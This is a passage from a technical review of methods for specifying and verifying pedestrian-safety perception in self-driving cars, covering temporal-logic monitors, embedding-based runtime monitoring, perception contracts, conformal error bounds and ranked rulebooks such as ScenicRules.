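The worst-case checking time also grows with the square of the number of frames. Checking this rule on 200 frames with up to 24 objects took 47 seconds, which is acceptable for recordings but too slow for a car to use while driving. A rule that only required every box to stay within a fixed area took 0.008 seconds on the same 200 frames.

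*PerceMon* is fast enough to run in a car because it keeps only the few frames that a rule needs. With ten objects in view, it checked the backward-looking rule in about half a millisecond on average, well within the 40 milliseconds between frames from a camera recording 25 frames a second. However, doubling the number of objects from five to ten made the check nearly 40 times slower. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't test more than ten, though a busy crossing can easily have more people than that. Their simulated scenes included a cyclist crossing a badly lit road and a half-hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping out, but they reported only how long the monitor took, not how often the detector broke the rules.

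### Mistakes in the datasets

In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) used TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet. They argue that such checks give useful information even when the recordings are unlabelled.

The checks can also find mistakes in the labels. KITTI's tracking benchmark contains 21 labelled recordings, in which people marked some objects as "largely occluded" (mostly hidden). Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked these marks with their rule about hidden objects and found inconsistencies in 17 recordings. In one recording of 390 frames, the monitor took less than two seconds to find three frames in which the mark on a car didn't fit with the others. An inconsistency isn't proof of an error, since an unlabelled tree or wall could also hide a car. But researchers use these labels as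 ground truth when they test detectors, so mistakes in the labels affect the detectors' scores.

In another dataset, nuScenes, the monitor checked that any car driving towards the ego vehicle had also been present in the previous frame. One scene violated this rule because a car visible in the camera image had no label in the first frame but had one in the next. The monitor could detect the missing label only because the car was labelled later.

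### Someone the detector never reports

If the detector had missed the car in every frame, the rule would have held. These rules can't fail because of a person whom perception never reports, and neither can the naive formula when it covers only reported pedestrians. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume for most of their formulas that "Object detector always detects objects." A detector that mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian in every frame also passes.

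An engineer who tried only to reduce the number of violations could make the car more dangerous. A detector that finds a person in dark clothing in half the frames repeatedly breaks the rule about vanishing pedestrians. If the engineer raises the confidence required to report an object, the detector may stop reporting the person at all, which would also end the violations.

Anand Balakrishnan, who led the 2019 work, compared the method to car crash tests, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he was a student. The comparison is only partly right, because engineers in a crash test know where the dummy is. A consistency check uses only what the perception system reports, so it can expose contradictions in those reports but can't reveal a pedestrian the system never detected.

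STPL itself does not have this limitation. Engineers can write a formula about the differences between perception's output and the ground truth, but they then need labelled recordings.

### Cars without a list of objects

A car that runs on a single end-to-end network may not produce a list of objects. If the network keeps a recognisable perception stage, engineers can apply TQTL or STPL to that stage's output. Other networks turn each picture into an embedding, a long series of numbers that the rest of the network uses to choose an action. A formula that begins "for every pedestrian" can't be evaluated on an embedding, because the embedding has no separate entry for each pedestrian.

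Engineers could run a separate detector alongside the driving network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that this detector would add its own errors and need extending whenever a rule used a new concept. Another problem is that the check would apply to the extra detector's output, while the driving network might be responding to something else.

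They propose embedding temporal logic (ETL), in which engineers define a concept with example pictures. A network called an encoder turns the examples and the current picture into embeddings. The encoder's training tends to place similar scenes close together, so the concept counts as present if the current embedding is close enough to the nearest example:

min d(z_t, z_g) ≤ ε

Here z_t is the embedding of the current picture, z_g is the embedding of an example picture, d is the distance between them, ε is a threshold, and the minimum is over all the examples. Engineers can combine such conditions using the operators "always", "eventually" and "until". For a car, they might collect pictures of people just in front of the bumper and require that the embedding of the camera's view never come close to the embedding of any of those pictures.

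Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm. The examples show an object that the gripper has not grasped, the threshold is 0.409, and the rule is that the object always remains ungrasped. In four successive pictures, the distances to the nearest example are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold, because the gripper has now closed on the object, so the rule fails with a robustness of about −0.02. This number has no physical unit, unlike the robustness of a rule about distance on the road.

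### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines what the concept means, and Kapoor and colleagues set it using recordings in which the true answer for every frame is known. One method tries each distance in the recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the monitor reports).

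The other method, conformal calibration, is designed to miss as little as possible. For each recording, it finds the frames in which the concept is really present and takes the largest distance among them, which is that of the hardest frame to recognise. It then sorts these distances and picks one near the top. With 40 recordings and an accepted error rate of 10%, it picks the 37th smallest. Kapoor and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90%, the monitor will then recognise the concept in every frame of a new recording that contains it.

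The proof requires the new recording to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a threshold calibrated in summer would carry no guarantee in snow. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a threshold so large that every picture counted would satisfy it.

### How well embedding temporal logic worked

Kapoor and colleagues didn't test ETL on road driving. Their closest experiment to it uses a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed on a flat surface and can only steer. They recorded 100 runs and used 40 for calibration and 60 for testing.

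| Concept | Precision, best F1 | Recall, best F1 | Precision, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle has reached the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Vehicle is too close to the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Conformal calibration raised recall for the goal, as intended, but slightly lowered it for the obstacle, where a miss would be dangerous. About three in ten warnings about the obstacle were false with either threshold. The monitor agreed with the ground truth in 96.5% of frames, but the vehicle was rarely near the obstacle, and the published rates imply that a monitor that never gave a warning would have agreed in about 93%.

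In three simulated tasks with robot arms, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use embeddings. With the conformal threshold, ETL averaged 0.789, about the same as the better of those two methods. On five real recordings of robot arms, ETL scored 0.813, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, scored 0.390. That model was small and dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how ETL compares with current models.

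A further test with real robots shows how the method fails. The monitor had to detect when a gripper had released an object. It detected every release, but only 16% of its reports were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before grasping an object as after releasing it. The published figures imply that the monitor reported a release in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues still gave it a perfect score for recognising that the robot held the object and then released it. Every recording contained that sequence, so a monitor that constantly reported a release was unlikely to get the order wrong.

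A similar problem could arise on a street, where two pictures of the same road, one with a distant pedestrian and one without, may have closer embeddings than pictures of pedestrians on two different roads. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that ETL depends on the encoder separating the relevant concepts. For the real robots, they used an encoder trained on recordings from the same collection because it separated the stages of the tasks better than a general-purpose encoder.

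### What a reader can check

A reader can see what an STPL rule requires and run it on a recording. If the recording violates the rule, they can find the frame and objects responsible and judge whether the rule or the detector was wrong. They can't tell from the output alone whether the perception system missed someone.

An ETL rule is harder to judge because it covers every picture whose embedding falls within the threshold, and nobody can list all these pictures or describe them in words. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the conditions are "not yet fully interpretable in human-understandable terms". A reader can follow the rule's "always" and "eventually", look at the example pictures, and recompute the distances, but the only practical way to check what else the rule covers is to try it on more labelled pictures. If engineers retrain the encoder, the distances change, so the engineers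 have to repeat the calibration and these checks even though the formula and the example pictures are the same.

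## Perception contracts: how wrong the detector may be

A perception contract takes its limits from a safety proof, whereas the thresholds in a consistency rule usually come from an engineer's judgement. Engineers first work out which perception errors the rest of the car can tolerate, and prove that the car is safe as long as the errors stay within those limits. They then test whether the real detector stays within them. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the needle 5 mph below the speed limit will never exceed it.

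Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed much of this work, mostly for lane keeping, but a pedestrian makes a simpler example. Suppose a car approaches a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h and needs 25.7 m to respond and stop, as on the dry road in the earlier example. Its controller starts braking once the reported distance is 30 m or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. While the pedestrian is more than 27 m away, the contract can allow any report, including none, because the car will receive at least one more picture before it is too late to stop. At 27 m, the reported distance must be at most 30 m, so perception may overestimate the true distance by up to 3 m.

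A missed pedestrian counts as an infinite overestimate, which this contract allows at 60 m but forbids at 27 m. The acceptable error therefore depends on the state of the car and its surroundings. A slower car needs less room to stop, so its contract could allow misses at shorter distances.

### What has to be proved and what has to be tested

The proof starts from an invariant, a set R of safe states that the car never leaves once it is inside. Engineers use ordinary methods for control systems to prove that the controller keeps the car in R if perception is perfect. The contract then gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions that it must meet:

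- **Conformance:** for every state x in R, and in every environment that the contract covers, the real perception system's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in R.

Here g(z) is the controller's command when it receives the estimate z, and f gives the state that results from that command. If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it is still in R after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) proves a general version of this theorem. The general version also requires the model of the environment to allow everything the real environment can do.

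Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on the controller and the car's motion. Conformance also depends on what the camera sees, so they have to test it instead of proving it, using pictures for which they know the true state.

### Testing a lane-keeping camera

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to a simulated electric vehicle. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and the perception system uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. The car must stay within 2 m of the centre. The invariant is stricter and requires that the car's tracking error, calculated from its true distance and angle, never increase from one step to the next.

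The researchers considered positions up to 1.2 m from the centre and angles up to 15°, and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells. They constructed a separate bound for each cell:

1. They ran the perception system on simulated pictures from the cell and fitted a linear formula for its typical estimate, given the true position and angle. This formula includes any systematic bias, such as always placing the car too far to the left.
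2. An optimisation program searched for the estimate closest to the typical one that would make the controller increase the tracking error.
3. They drew a circle around the typical estimate, with a radius just short of that harmful estimate. Every estimate inside the circle is acceptable.
4. They ran the perception system on further pictures and counted how many of its estimates fell inside the circle.

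The data determine the centre of the circle, but the safety proof determines its size, so widely scattered errors lower a detector's score in the last step but don't loosen its contract. Hsieh and colleagues also used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every estimate in the circles.

With 160 cells, the perception system met the contract in more than 90% of the test pictures in several cells. Scores were generally higher with smaller cells and when the test used only two-lane roads instead of a mix of two, four and six lanes. In the 2022 version of *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues tested at least 300 pictures per cell. They calculate with 90% confidence that the true rate in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. A measured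 90% therefore supports a claim that the true rate is at least about 84%. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so on average up to 16 of the 160 claims could be wrong.

Even a true rate of 90% would not satisfy the theorem, which requires every estimate to be acceptable. One unacceptable estimate may only increase the tracking error for one step without taking the car out of its lane, but the proof no longer rules out a series of them. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading these rates as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled positions, angles and simulated environments uniformly, and a real car doesn't encounter them all equally often.

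### The bound depends on the proof

The perception system scored worst in the car's safest states, when it was near the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead. This is because the invariant doesn't allow the tracking error to increase, so a car with zero error has to stay exactly on course. Almost any mistake in the estimate will move it slightly off, so the circle of acceptable estimates shrinks to nearly nothing.

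The result is reversed if the car only has to stay within its lane. Astorga and colleagues observe that perception can then make larger errors in the middle than near the edge. They also recommend relaxing the stricter invariant so that the car must move towards the centre only when it is some distance away. The same estimate of the same road can therefore violate one contract and satisfy another, even though both come from valid safety proofs. Engineers need to choose a proof, preferably one that demands no more than safety requires, before they give a contract to a supplier of detectors.

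Astorga and colleagues let software find the contract's shape. One program proposes a formula that includes all the estimates in a labelled sample. Another checks whether every estimate the formula allows preserves the invariant, and returns a counterexample if one does not. One resulting contract, for a small region of states, is:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

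The true distance from the centre is y and the true heading is θ, while d and ψ are the estimates of these with their signs reversed. For a perfect estimate, y + d and θ + ψ are both zero, so the last part of the formula applies and holds. That part limits the heading error to 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°, in one direction but sets no limit in the other, presumably because those errors only make the car steer back towards the centre. A person can read this formula and check an estimate against it, but Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could easily write one like it.

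### Which weather the contract covers

Conformance applies only to the environments that the contract covers, so engineers can also use contracts to find out where a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a vision-based aircraft landing system and for a drone flying through gates. Its method identifies conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and others that could make landing unsafe, such as a low sun. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from staying safe to reaching a goal. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and requires the function's value to keep falling for every estimate that the contract allows.

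For a car, the equivalent result would be a list of lighting and weather conditions in which its detector meets the contract. The manufacturer could then exclude all other conditions from the operational design domain. Such a list is more useful than a single accuracy figure for all weather, provided the car can detect when it has left the permitted conditions.

### Correcting estimates while driving

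A car on the road can't look up M(x), because it doesn't know the true state x. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For each estimate, they calculate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a method that also starts from the perceived value and learns how large the error could be.

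Miao and colleagues tested their correction on simulated cars following another vehicle in various weather conditions. The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of the 45 scenarios where it became unsafe without it, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to complete the corrected scenarios. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to conformance, because the sets of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always include the true state.

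This correction would be hard to use for missed pedestrians. If the detector sometimes misses a person standing 27 m away, it could report nobody whether the road is empty or that person is there. The car would have to assume the riskier case and brake whenever the detector reported nobody. To avoid this, engineers have to consider how likely a miss is.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

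*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted from 2021 and 2023 papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, calculates the probability that a car with an imperfect detector stops at a crosswalk. The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector gives each label to objects of each true class.

The car drives towards the crosswalk along a road divided into cells 1 m long. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. If not, it must not stop there. In either case, it must never stop earlier. At each step, the detector labels whatever is at the crosswalk as a pedestrian, an obstacle or nothing, and the controller chooses the car's speed based on that label.

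The confusion matrix gives the probability of each label. Badithela and colleagues ran PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes. Within 10 m, it labelled 1,849 pedestrians correctly, labelled 56 as obstacles and missed 1,002. For a pedestrian within 10 m, the car therefore receives the label "pedestrian" with a probability of 63.6%, "obstacle" with 1.9% and "nothing" with 34.5%. Each label determines the car's speed and therefore its next cell. This makes the drive a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Existing software can then add up the probabilities of all drives that meet the requirement.

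A confusion matrix for individual objects can make the car look worse than it is. If three people are waiting together and the detector finds two, a planner that stops for any pedestrian still makes the right decision. Badithela and colleagues therefore replaced the object labels with statements that the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian". In one version, they evaluated each statement over a whole 10 m band of distance around the car. In another, they divided each band into patches about as wide as a car. The table gives detection rates calculated from their published counts.

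| Distance from car | Individual pedestrians detected | Bands with a pedestrian where the detector reported one | Patches with a pedestrian where the detector reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 63.6% | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| 11–20 m | 66.2% | 78.1% | 65.1% |
| 21–30 m | 62.3% | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| 31–40 m | 60.2% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| All | 63.3% | 74.8% | 63.0% |

The calculated probability of stopping correctly was highest with whole bands, lowest with individual objects, and in between with patches. But the bands are too generous because they extend all the way round the car, so the detector gets credit for finding someone behind the car even if it misses the person on the crosswalk. With patches, this credit largely disappears, and the overall detection rate is almost the same as for individual pedestrians. Ignoring harmless errors makes the result less pessimistic, but it is only valid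 if engineers define "harmless" at the level of detail that the planner uses.

Detecting more pedestrians doesn't always make the car more likely to meet the requirement, because a detector that reports pedestrians more readily will also make the car stop at empty crosswalks, which the requirement forbids. Badithela and colleagues conclude that the best balance between missed pedestrians and false detections depends on the controller and on the requirement for the whole car.

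### Working backwards to a detection rate

The calculation also works in reverse. In a further example, Badithela and colleagues require the car to behave correctly for a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. By simulating many detection rates, they found a straight line that stays below the car's actual probability of success:

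probability of success ≥ 1.58 × detection rate − 0.622

This line is valid for detection rates of at least 60%. Combining it with the requirement gives a contract for the detector:

detection rate ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and at least 0.6

The detector must find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit and about 71% at 5 units. SMIRK's developers took their 93% from a published example instead of deriving it this way.

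The numbers are only an illustration, since the requirement falls to a 50% chance of success at 5 units and to zero at 10. At the 63.6% detection rate measured within 10 m, the line would guarantee success only about 38% of the time. Even for a perfect detector, with which the controller would always succeed, it guarantees only 95.8%. Its advantage is that a straight line is simple to combine with other contracts.

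Badithela and colleagues found that the probability of success came close to 1 when the detection rate exceeded 99%. They acknowledge that their results for the real detector fall far short of the usual targets, which allow between one failure in a million and one in a billion. They expect better results from combining several sensors and from tracking, which keeps a pedestrian on record when the detector misses them in one frame. Their model assumes that nothing at the crosswalk moves, that the detector locates objects perfectly, and that its output in each frame is a new random draw from the confusion matrix.

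### Ten misses in a row

As with SMIRK's 7% limit, the probability of a crash depends heavily on how the misses are distributed. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car hits them only if it misses them in ten particular frames in a row. If the misses are independent, as the Markov chain assumes, the probability of a crash is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If the detector misses one person in ten in every frame and always detects the other nine, the probability is 10⁻¹. A crash is a billion times more likely in the second case, even though both detectors have the same confusion matrix.

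Real detectors are probably somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if a miss in one frame changes the probability of a miss in the next, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 90% | 1 in 26 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 10 |

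Misses are likely to be correlated, because two pictures taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes, the same light and almost the same pose. Whatever made the detector miss the person in the first picture is usually still there in the second. Software can strengthen the correlation. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once. Tracking helps with isolated misses, but not when the detector has never reported the person.

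A requirement on accuracy per frame is not enough to specify safety. A strict perception contract avoids this problem by requiring an acceptable estimate in every state, so a single unacceptable miss violates it. A probabilistic requirement has to limit failures per encounter instead, and engineers have to test it on encounters, which takes many more recordings. If a detector gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a fatal series of misses, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one encounter in 1,000 would end that way.

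### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction, the method behind Kapoor and colleagues' conformal calibration, uses a sample of past errors on labelled data to bound the next error. To bound the error in a pedestrian's distance, engineers could take 99 labelled pictures and calculate how much perception overestimated the distance in each. The bound is the 95th smallest of these errors. The error in a new picture will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 95%, whatever kind of detector is used.

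In general, for n labelled errors and an accepted failure rate α, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Engineers can repeat this for separate ranges of distance, speed or lighting to get a bound that depends on the state, then compare it with the contract. In the example at the start of this section, the contract allows an overestimate of 3 m when the pedestrian is 27 m away. A conformal bound of 2 m at that distance would meet it, with a probability of at least 95% for each picture.

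Misses count as infinite errors here too. A detector that misses pedestrians in 10% of pictures will have about ten infinite errors in a typical sample of 99, so its 95% bound will usually be infinite. The engineers would then have to improve the detector or accept a higher failure rate.

As with embedding temporal logic, the guarantee holds only if the new picture comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Even a change to the controller can break this assumption, because a car that brakes later records pedestrians from different distances and at different speeds. The 95% is also an average, so the detector could meet it while doing much worse for people in unusual clothing, as long as such people are rare in the sample.

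A 95% guarantee for one frame doesn't give a 95% guarantee for a whole approach to a crosswalk. Engineers can solve this by using only the largest error in each approach, just as Kapoor and colleagues used only the largest value from each recording. The bound then covers every frame of a new approach, however strongly the errors are correlated. But each approach now provides only one data point, and a finite bound requires at least 1/α − 1 data points, where α is the allowed failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 labelled approaches. The bound would be the largest error in any of them, so it would be infinite if the detector missed even one necessary detection.

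All these methods need ground truth for the labelled sample. Astorga and colleagues suggest testing in places where extra sensors measure the true state, and Hsieh and colleagues mention accurate GPS. Such measurements work well for lane keeping, where the unknown is the car's own position. For pedestrians on a public street, engineers usually have to rely on hand labels.

Badithela and colleagues counted everything the nuScenes annotators labeled "human" as a pedestrian, so their result depends on the annotators' decisions. If the annotators and the detector both missed someone, that person does not appear in the confusion matrix as a missed pedestrian, and the calculated probability of stopping is too high.

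## Ranking and measuring violations: rulebooks

A perception contract helps only if the car has a safe action available once it knows where everyone is. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car in Austin that could not both avoid a scooter rider and stay in its lane. The rider fell from the bike lane onto the road in front of the car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A true/false specification that requires both is false whether the car swerves or runs over the rider, so a planner can't use it to choose between them.

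STL robustness gives a number instead of a true-or-false verdict, but it doesn't reliably rank violations when one formula joins several rules. When rules are joined by "and", the formula's robustness is the smallest of their values, whatever the units. Suppose a car comes 0.5 m too close to a pedestrian while driving 1 km/h over the speed limit. The margins are −0.5 and −1, so speeding counts as the worse violation. If the engineer measures speed in metres per second instead, the margins become −0.5 and −0.28, and coming too close to the pedestrian counts as worse.

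### What a rulebook is

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a different kind of specification in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone on the scene, and returns a number. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. The order can be partial, so two rules may have equal rank or no ranking between them.

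A rulebook forbids no outcome outright. If all the possible outcomes are terrible, the car still has to choose the least terrible one, so each rule must measure how badly it is broken. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding, a car that has to speed scores no better by speeding less. Censi and colleagues suggest returning the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

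Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle in its lane.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | longer than a |
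| c | no | yes | no | longer than b |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between and are not ranked against each other. Path a is the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c. If the engineer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c is the best path, and if the ranking is reversed, b is the best.

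### One weighted cost

Many planners and benchmarks instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a planner adds 10 penalty points for each metre by which the car comes too close to a pedestrian, and 1 point for each m/s² of braking beyond a comfortable 2 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² keeps the full clearance and gives a penalty of 6 points. Braking within the comfortable limit brings the car half a metre too close and gives a penalty of 5 points, so the planner chooses this option and sacrifices the pedestrian's clearance for the passengers' comfort.

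Raising the weight on clearance to 100 reverses this choice, but engineers still have to find a weight that works in every situation. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that good weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret, and often require engineers to rescale the quantities first.

With strict priority, no improvement in comfort or any other less important goal can make up for lost clearance. The drawback is that this holds even when the loss is only a millimetre. Halder and colleagues give an example in which one path violates the more important rule by 3.005 and the less important rule by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. Strict priority selects the first path because of the negligible difference of 0.001 under the more important rule.

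### How ScenicRules measures harm to pedestrians

*ScenicRules*, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, contains 19 rules and a set of traffic scenarios written in Scenic. Rule 1 is the naive formula in terms of shapes:

G ( for every vulnerable road user j: p₀(t) ∩ p_j(t) = ∅ )

Here p₀(t) is the area the car covers at time t, p_j(t) is the area person j covers, and ∅ means that the two areas share no point. If the car hits someone, the rule's violation score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the kinetic energy the person gains.

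Unlike the naive formula, this score distinguishes a light impact from a severe one. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 50 km/h scores about five times as much as one at 22 km/h. These were the two cars' impact speeds in the earlier example, where a pedestrian stepped out 20 m ahead and neither car was responsible under RSS.

However, energy is an odd measure of harm because it also grows with the person's mass. The table gives the scores for a 1,500 kg car, assuming that the car and the person move at the same speed after the impact.

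| Person hit | Car at 18 km/h | Car at 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 75 kg | 2.6 kJ | 10.4 kJ |
| Child, 25 kg | 0.9 kJ | 3.6 kJ |

At the same speed, hitting the child scores only about a third as much as hitting the adult, although nobody would consider it a third as bad. The measure that Censi and colleagues suggest has the same flaw. Engineers could instead use the probability of serious injury, but they would need injury data for people of different ages and sizes.

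### Rules that apply before contact

Four other rules concern vulnerable road users whom the car has not hit.

- **Time to collision** must stay above a threshold, assuming that the car keeps its velocity and the person suddenly stops. If a pedestrian is 25 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the violation score is 0.2.
- **Acknowledgment** requires the car to slow down sufficiently if it is approaching someone faster than a set speed and will come within a set distance of them. The score is the amount by which its acceleration exceeds the permitted value.
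- **Clearance** requires a minimum distance from each person. There is one rule for people on the road and another for people off it, so the two distances can differ. The score is the largest shortfall.

The time-to-collision rule does not cover a child who is running towards the road but has not reached the car's path, because there would be no collision if the child suddenly stopped. The acknowledgment rule can cover this case because it is based on where the child will be over the next few seconds.

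### Why plain robustness was not enough

Chang and colleagues use STL for many of the rules but change the violation measure for some of them. Rule 3, for example, requires the car to stay within the drivable area. They score a violation by adding the area of the car that is outside to the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. Without the distance term, the score would stop growing once the whole car was outside, so a car that covers 9 m² would score 9 whether it stopped 1 m or 5 m from the edge. Adding the squared distance raises these scores to 10 and 34.

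They compare two ways to measure how far the car falls short of the required clearance from other vehicles. The default takes the largest shortfall during the drive, as STL robustness does, and the alternative adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose one path is 0.5 m too close at a single moment, and another is 0.2 m too close at four moments. The default favours the second path, because its largest shortfall is 0.2 m rather than 0.5 m. The alternative favours the first, because its shortfalls add up to 0.5 m rather than 0.8 m.

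In Chang and colleagues' comparison with human judgements, this change reversed only six of the rulebook's preferences. Changing the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road had more effect. By default, the whole car must stay on that side. When they required this only of the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement with the human judges fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Both versions are reasonable readings of "keep to the correct side".

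### Adding up the broken rules

*ScenicRules* also combines the results of a drive into one number, the error value. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In an example with four rules, "no collision" has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it, so its weight is 4. The last two, including clearance on the right, have none below, so they each have a weight of 1. A drive that breaks "no collision" and clearance on the right has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

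Breaking all the rules except "no collision" gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is less than 8. The powers of two ensure that each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. But the error value depends only on which rules the car broke, so a touch at walking pace adds as much as a fatal collision. To compare severity, engineers must use the separate violation scores.

### Do people agree with the ranking?

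Nineteen rules can be partially ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. They tested this ranking on Reasonable Crowd, a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people compared pairs of possible paths for the car. They left out the groups for progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset. The other five, from highest to lowest priority, were safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (behaving predictably), and precautionary measures.

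| Method | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| *ScenicRules*, default thresholds | 80.9% |
| *ScenicRules*, thresholds tuned to the judgements | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

Each figure has a margin of about two or three percentage points, so the differences are too small to show which method is best. The default rulebook was not trained on these judgements but did as well as the learned models, and a person can look up which rule decided each case. A typical person's judgements matched the overall preference about 84% of the time, so 81% is close to what one can reasonably expect.

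Chang and colleagues also tried every order of the groups in each scenario, keeping the safety-critical rules at the top, but the best orders reached only 86.0% agreement. The remaining disagreements must come from the formulas, the thresholds, the fixed top group or the judges, because reordering the other groups would not remove them. The comparison also doesn't show whether people accept ranking pedestrian safety above progress and comfort, since it included neither.

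### Testing two driving agents

Chang and colleagues then tested two simple driving agents in the simulator MetaDrive. One follows a given path, and the other is a learned policy that comes with the simulator. They used 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, and ran each scenario 30 times. The table covers the scenarios with vulnerable road users, with error values rescaled so that 1 means the car broke every rule.

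| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Path follower | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Ordinary | Learned policy | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident | Path follower | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident | Learned policy | 92.7% | 0.105 |

These percentages include runs in which the car broke only a comfort rule, and the software searched for bad runs instead of sampling typical ones, so the percentages are not collision rates. The average error value is more informative because it gives more weight to the important rules. By that measure, the path follower did better in ordinary traffic and the learned policy did better in near-accidents. The learned policy broke all 19 rules at least once, including the rule against hitting vulnerable road users. Neither agent resembles a commercial driving system, so the results mainly show that the benchmark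 can find and distinguish failures.

### Planning with ranked rules

A benchmark applies the rules after the drive, but a planner has to apply them while choosing a path. The usual method for ranked rules is to minimise the violation of the most important rule, then minimise the next without making the first any worse, and so on. This is slow, so Halder and colleagues assign each violation one of a few levels and combine the levels into one number. Using levels also stops negligible differences from deciding the outcome.

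In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, followed by making progress and then staying in the lane. The combined violation score is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation.

| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Lane violation (0–3) | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
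| Overtakes and does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
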